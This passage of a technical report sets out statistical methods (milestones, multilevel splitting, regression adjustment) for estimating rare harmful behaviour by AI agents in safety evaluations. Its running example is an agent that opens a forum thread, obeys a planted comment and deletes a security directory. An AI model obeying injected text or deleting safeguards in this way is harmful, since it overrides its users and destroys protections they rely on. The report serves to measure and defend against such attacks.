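where Mᵢ means passing milestone i and the bar means "given". If the agent passes each of three milestones 10% of the time, the estimate is 0.1%. A few hundred runs can measure a 10% rate reasonably well, whereas measuring a 0.1% rate directly takes tens of thousands.

Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, compared the method with whole runs on ten short tasks, using GPT-4o and GPT-3.5. They did 100 whole runs of each task and 100 runs per milestone. They started later milestones from randomly chosen successes by the model itself instead of a person's solutions.

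When a whole run counted as successful only if the agent gave the right answer at every milestone, in order, the whole-run success rate fell within the milestone estimate's 97.5% interval for nine of the ten tasks. When every run with a correct final answer counted as successful, the rate was above the interval for seven tasks. The table shows four of the ten tasks.

| Task | Milestone estimate | Whole runs, all milestones in order | Whole runs, final answer only |
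|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle hunt through folders | 39% | 46% | 79% |
| Refrigerant volumes | 56% | 58% | 91% |
| Sales spreadsheet | 77% | 73% | 95% |
| Repeated doubling | 95% | 96% | 96% |

Højmark and colleagues attribute the shortfall to successful runs that took another route. A fixed sequence of milestones leaves those runs out, so the method tends to underestimate what an agent can do, which is the more dangerous error in a risk assessment.

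The agreement on nine tasks suggests that partial runs can reproduce whole-run rates when they start from the model's own states and both kinds of run have to follow the same route. However, these tasks took at most 30 messages, and the models are now several generations old.

In the tenth task, the milestone estimate was 0.1% and the whole-run rate was 1%. Only seven of the first 100 attempts had passed the first milestone, all with poor solutions. When the researchers started the second milestone from a person's solution instead, the estimate rose about fortyfold, to 4.3%. The whole-run rate comes from a single success in 100 runs, so it is too uncertain to show which estimate was closer.

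### How many attempts a clean record covers

Testers often find no successes at any milestone. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this a clean sheet and ask how many attempts an agent could make in real use before its risk of completing the task exceeds a chosen limit. They apply their method to a result from Phuong and colleagues, in which two early Gemini models each failed all ten runs at each of four milestones.

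In their model, the agent must pass the milestones in order. Each try at the next milestone uses one attempt. A success moves the agent forward, and a failure sends it back to its last checkpoint. The answer depends heavily on where that checkpoint is.

Let pᵢ be the chance of passing milestone i in one attempt. The probability of 40 failures is

(1 − p₁)¹⁰ × (1 − p₂)¹⁰ × (1 − p₃)¹⁰ × (1 − p₄)¹⁰.

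At 97.5% confidence, the tester can rule out any set of rates that makes this probability less than 2.5%. Among the remaining sets, four successes in a row are most likely when all four rates are equal. Solving (1 − p)⁴⁰ = 0.025 gives p = 8.81%, so the probability of four successes in a row is at most 0.0881⁴, or about 1 in 16,600.

Suppose every failure sends the agent back to the start. To complete the task within B attempts, it needs four consecutive successes, and these can end at attempt 4, 5 or any later one up to B. There are B − 3 such positions, so

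risk ≤ (B − 3) × 0.0881⁴.

This stays below 1% as long as B − 3 is at most 166, which allows 169 attempts. A computer-assisted proof raises the limit to 185.

Now suppose that when an attempt fails, the agent loses only that attempt. It then needs four successes anywhere among the B attempts. At a success rate of 8.81%, the chance of at least four successes is 0.82% in ten attempts and 1.2% in eleven, so the same 40 failures cover only ten attempts.

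A single save point after the second milestone removes most of the benefit of resets. The agent then needs two separate pairs of consecutive successes, which can fall in (B − 2)(B − 3)/2 possible positions among B attempts. This is 153 for 20 attempts and 171 for 21, so the bound allows only 20 attempts.

| What a failure erases | Attempts covered at 1% risk |
|---|---|
| All progress | 169 (185 with the computer-assisted proof) |
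| Progress since the halfway point | 20 |
| Nothing except the attempt | 10 |

When successes are rare, the risk is roughly Bp⁴ if failures erase all progress and (Bp)⁴/24 if they erase none. Doubling the number of attempts doubles the risk in the first case and multiplies it by 16 in the second. To show that a million attempts carry a risk of at most 1 in 10,000, a tester needs about 1,200 failed runs in the first case and about 16 million in the second.

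Software agents often keep their progress after a failure. In the installation task, a library stays on the disk when a later command fails, and the agent can try again from there. Starting each session on a clean machine comes closer to a full reset, unless memory files, a stolen password or access to an outside account carry over. A tester who can't show that failures erase progress should use the figure of ten.

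### What the transport assumption requires

These limits apply to real use only if the transport assumption holds, so that success rates in real use are no higher than those from prepared states. This must be true whatever the agent has done so far, not just on average.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show why by considering a hidden cause that decides every attempt in a campaign, their term for a series of attempts at the whole task. Suppose that in some campaigns the agent decides early on to follow any advice it finds online and passes every milestone, while in the others it passes none. If this happens in 8.8% of campaigns, and each of the 40 milestone tests starts a new campaign, the agent still has a 2.5% chance of failing all 40. The tester would calculate a risk of 0.006% for four attempts, but the real risk would be 8.8%, because an agent that passes the first milestone is certain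 to pass the rest.

A weaker link between stages causes a smaller error in the same direction. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains that the relevant success rate at each step is the rate among runs that succeeded at all earlier steps. If runs that succeed at early steps are also more likely to succeed at later ones, multiplying the overall success rates of the steps understates the chance of completing them all.

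The model also leaves out other routes to the goal and agents that improve from one attempt to the next. Other routes were the main source of error in Højmark and colleagues' comparison. A tester can check the transport assumption at the early milestones by comparing success rates from prepared states with those from states reached in whole runs. The assumption remains untested at any late milestones that no whole run reaches.

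### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting, a method that goes back to research on particle transmission in the early 1950s, also breaks a rare event into likelier stages. Unlike Phuong and colleagues' method, it starts every stage from states that the agent reached itself. Lagnoux and Lezaud (2018), in *Multilevel branching splitting algorithm for estimating rare event probabilities*, analyse a version that a tester could apply to agents as follows:

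1. Start N runs from the first step, and save a checkpoint whenever one reaches the first level.
2. Fork each checkpoint R₁ times, let the forks continue, and save a checkpoint whenever one reaches the second level.
3. Fork these R₂ times, and continue in the same way up to the last level.
4. Divide the number of runs that end in harm by N × R₁ × R₂ × ….

The division corrects for the extra copies and makes the estimate unbiased, which means that it is right on average over many repetitions.

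Suppose the agent in the installation task opens the forum thread in 10% of runs, goes on to list the security directory in 10% of those, and deletes it in 10% of those. The overall risk is 0.1%. With ten forks per checkpoint, the variance of the estimate divided by the square of the true risk is

(1/N)(10 − 1) + (1/10N)(100 − 10) + (1/100N)(1,000 − 100) = 27/N.

A relative error of 10% requires this to equal 0.01, so N is 2,700. The tester starts 2,700 forks from the roughly 270 runs that open the thread, and another 2,700 from the roughly 270 forks that list the directory, for a total of 8,100 stage runs. With n ordinary whole runs, the same quantity is 0.999/(0.001n), so the tester would need 99,900 whole runs. If each whole run stops at its first failed stage, it contains 1.11 stages on average, and splitting takes about a fourteenth as many stage runs.

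These figures are based on the assumption that the agent is equally likely to go on to cause harm from every state at a given level. Lagnoux and Lezaud give an example in which this is false. Half of all runs enter a level in a state from which 0.1% reach the target, and 1% enter in a state from which 10% do. Two-thirds of the runs that reach the target pass through the rare state, but 98% of the forks start from the common one. With 100 forks per checkpoint, their formula gives a variance more than six times what it would be if both states were equally likely to lead to the target. The variance is higher because forks from the same checkpoint are correlated, which also limits how much a tester can learn from a single prefix. This correlation makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it.

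Other faults do bias the estimate, such as an incomplete restore or forks that affect one another through a shared database. The forks also need new randomness, which *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026) requires of its simulators too.

An agent may also skip a level, for example by deleting the directory without listing it first. If the tester stops every run that fails to reach the next level, the estimate misses these cases. To include them, the tester can let those runs finish and weight each harmful ending by its stage. A harmful ending among the original runs counts as 1/N, and one among the first set of forks counts as 1/(N × R₁).

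Adding levels helps only when success is rare. Using a simple model of computing effort, Lagnoux and Lezaud find no benefit in adding a level to a stage that at least one run in nine already passes. They also show that the number of forks should be about one divided by the chance of reaching the next level. With far fewer forks, the runs tend to die out, and with far more, the number of runs grows at every stage.

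If the tester has a score for how close a run is to harm, software can choose the levels during the test. *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (Innes and Ramamoorthy, 2024) applies this approach to a simulated self-driving car. The method started with 250 simulations and repeatedly replaced the 25 safest with copies of riskier ones, rerun from the point where each had crossed the current level. For three traffic rules, the average estimate was within about a third of the rate in 100,000 ordinary simulations. For the rarest violation, it was seven times too high. The method sometimes failed because all the remaining runs had the same score, so it could not choose among them.

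Distance from another car is easier to score than an agent's progress towards obeying a comment. An agent can list a directory out of caution, and one about to obey may give no sign beforehand. Recent studies of rare events in language models therefore tend not to fork tasks. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) applies adaptive splitting to a model's internal activity, and *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) applies a related method to prompts. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) makes failures more common by sampling from an altered distribution, then reweights the results to estimate the original rate. If the altered distribution rarely produces some of the failures that the original does, a few samples receive very large weights and the estimate becomes unreliable.

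### Correcting many partial runs with a few whole runs

When whole runs succeed more often, a tester can use some of them to correct a larger set of partial runs. Suppose a tester starts the agent midway through 500 tasks, from prepared states, and it succeeds in 60% of them. The tester also does whole runs of 50 of these tasks, chosen at random, with these results:

| | Whole run succeeds | Whole run fails | Total |
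|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-task run succeeds | 18 | 13 | 31 |
| Mid-task run fails | 2 | 17 | 19 |
| Total | 20 | 30 | 50 |

On the 50 shared tasks, the success rate is 62% for mid-task starts and 40% for whole runs. Subtracting this 22-point difference from 60% gives a corrected estimate of 38%. Because the difference is estimated from only 50 tasks, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 7.1 points, slightly larger than the 6.9 points from using the 50 whole runs alone.

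A regression adjustment uses the mid-task results more efficiently. It starts from the whole-run rate and corrects for the shared tasks being slightly easier than average, since 62% of them succeeded from mid-task compared with 60% overall:

estimate = 40% + b × (60% − 62%).

The best value of b is the covariance of the two results divided by the variance of the mid-task result:

b = (0.36 − 0.62 × 0.40) / (0.62 × 0.38) = 0.475.

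Here 0.36 is the share of tasks that succeeded both ways. The estimate is 39%. According to *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026), such a correction lowers the variance only if b is between zero and twice its best value. That upper limit is 0.95 here. Plain subtraction sets b to 1, so it slightly increases the variance.

With n whole runs among N mid-task runs, the variance of the adjusted estimate is

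p(1 − p) × ((1 − ρ²)/n + ρ²/N),

where p is the whole-run success rate and ρ is the correlation between the two results on the same task. In the example ρ is 0.47 and the standard error falls to 6.2 points. More mid-task runs would hardly help. *Sim2Val* (2025), which develops this adjustment for combining different test platforms, shows that the variance can't fall below 1 − ρ² times that of the whole runs alone. In the example, that means a standard error of at least 6.1 points.

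The adjusted estimate is as precise as one from about 62 whole runs, so the 500 mid-task runs added as much information as 12 more whole runs. If a mid-task run costs 30% as much as a whole run, as a fork of the installation task does on Fable 5.2, the 500 cost as much as 150 whole runs. Spending that money on whole runs would have reduced the standard error to about 3.5 points.

The variance formula also gives a break-even price. With the best division of the budget, buying mid-task runs for the adjustment pays off only if each costs less than

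((1 − √(1 − ρ²)) / ρ)²

of the price of a whole run.

| Correlation between the two results | Highest price at which mid-task runs pay off |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2% of a whole run |
| 0.47 | 6% |
| 0.77 | 22% |
| 0.9 | 39% |

High correlations are unlikely with one run of each kind per task, because even two whole runs of the same task often end differently. The highest correlation between repeated attempts that Mustahsan and colleagues found on GAIA was 0.77, and mid-task runs would usually do no better, even from perfectly realistic states. The adjustment is more useful when the cheaper measurement costs very little, as in *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), where one model's judgement cost about a sixteenth as much as that of the stronger model it stood in for. It also makes sense when the mid-task results already exist.

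The adjustment doesn't need the transport assumption, because the whole runs measure the gap directly, but the tasks for those runs must be chosen at random. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that a success rate depends on the mix of tasks as well as on the agent. If the tester saves money by picking the 50 shortest tasks, the adjustment will be wrong for the long ones.

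A small number of whole runs also can't confirm that a risk is very low. If 50 whole runs all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 5.8% at 95% confidence, no matter how many partial runs were also done.

### Choosing the mix of runs

A tester with a limited budget can decide as follows:

1. Define success and the range of tasks the result should cover. Draw tasks from that range at random.
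2. Do a pilot of about 50 whole runs, saving checkpoints along the way. Record how many runs reach the attack, how many stop earlier and how many succeed.
3. If the attack succeeds in more than about a tenth of the pilot runs, continue with whole runs. Add two or three forks from each run's checkpoint if saving and restoring cost little.
4. If successes are rare but many runs reach intermediate stages, use splitting. Place the levels so that roughly 10–30% of runs pass each one, and repeat the pilot if the agent's software or model changes.
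5. If no run reaches the stage of interest, use prepared states and report the result as a success rate from those states. Before multiplying milestone rates, decide what a failure erases in real use.
6. If the tester already has results from prepared states on the same tasks, calculate their correlation with the pilot's whole runs and apply the regression adjustment.
7. Set aside part of the budget for new whole runs that play no role in choosing the attacks, levels or checkpoints.

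In step 6, a tester who still has to buy the partial runs should first compare their price with the break-even price. When they are cheap enough, the best number of partial runs per whole run is

N/n = √( ρ² / (1 − ρ²) × cost of a whole run / cost of a partial run ).

If the correlation is 0.9 and a partial run costs a tenth as much as a whole run, this gives about 6.5 partial runs for each whole run. The tester then needs about half the budget that whole runs alone would take.

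For splitting, the tester should calculate the error by treating each original run and all its forks as a single observation. If only a few original runs produced all the harmful endings, the tester needs more original runs.

### What a report must state

Readers can judge a partial-run result only if they know where the runs started and how the tester checked them. The entries in the last column are invented.

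| Item | What to state | Example for the installation task |
|---|---|---|
| Source of each prefix | Who or what produced the earlier turns, how the tester chose them, any edits, and whether hidden reasoning was present | Turns 1–30 by the tested model in 40 separate runs, unedited, reasoning intact |
| Fidelity checks | The restore method, what it leaves out, and the results of the unchanged-restore test or, for a supplied history, of a harmless version | Virtual-machine snapshots; forum copied for each fork; no difference found, but one below 14 points could have gone unnoticed |
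| Forks per prefix | The number of prefixes, the number of forks from each, and how the error calculation groups them | 40 prefixes, three forks each, errors calculated by prefix |
| Whole-run comparison | The number of whole runs, how the tester chose their tasks, how many reached the attack, and the success rate under the same scoring rule | 60 new whole runs; 48 opened the thread; nine deleted the directory |

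A report should state whether its success rate is the share of runs that succeeded or the share of cases with at least one success in several tries, and whether the rate includes runs that never reached the attack. In the example, the attack succeeded in 15% of whole runs and 19% of those that opened the thread. A report that multiplies milestone rates should also state the number of attempts it covers, what a failure erases, and any evidence for the transport assumption.

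If a test included no whole runs, its report should describe the result as, for example, "30% from these 40 prefixes" and give no figure for the agent's overall risk.
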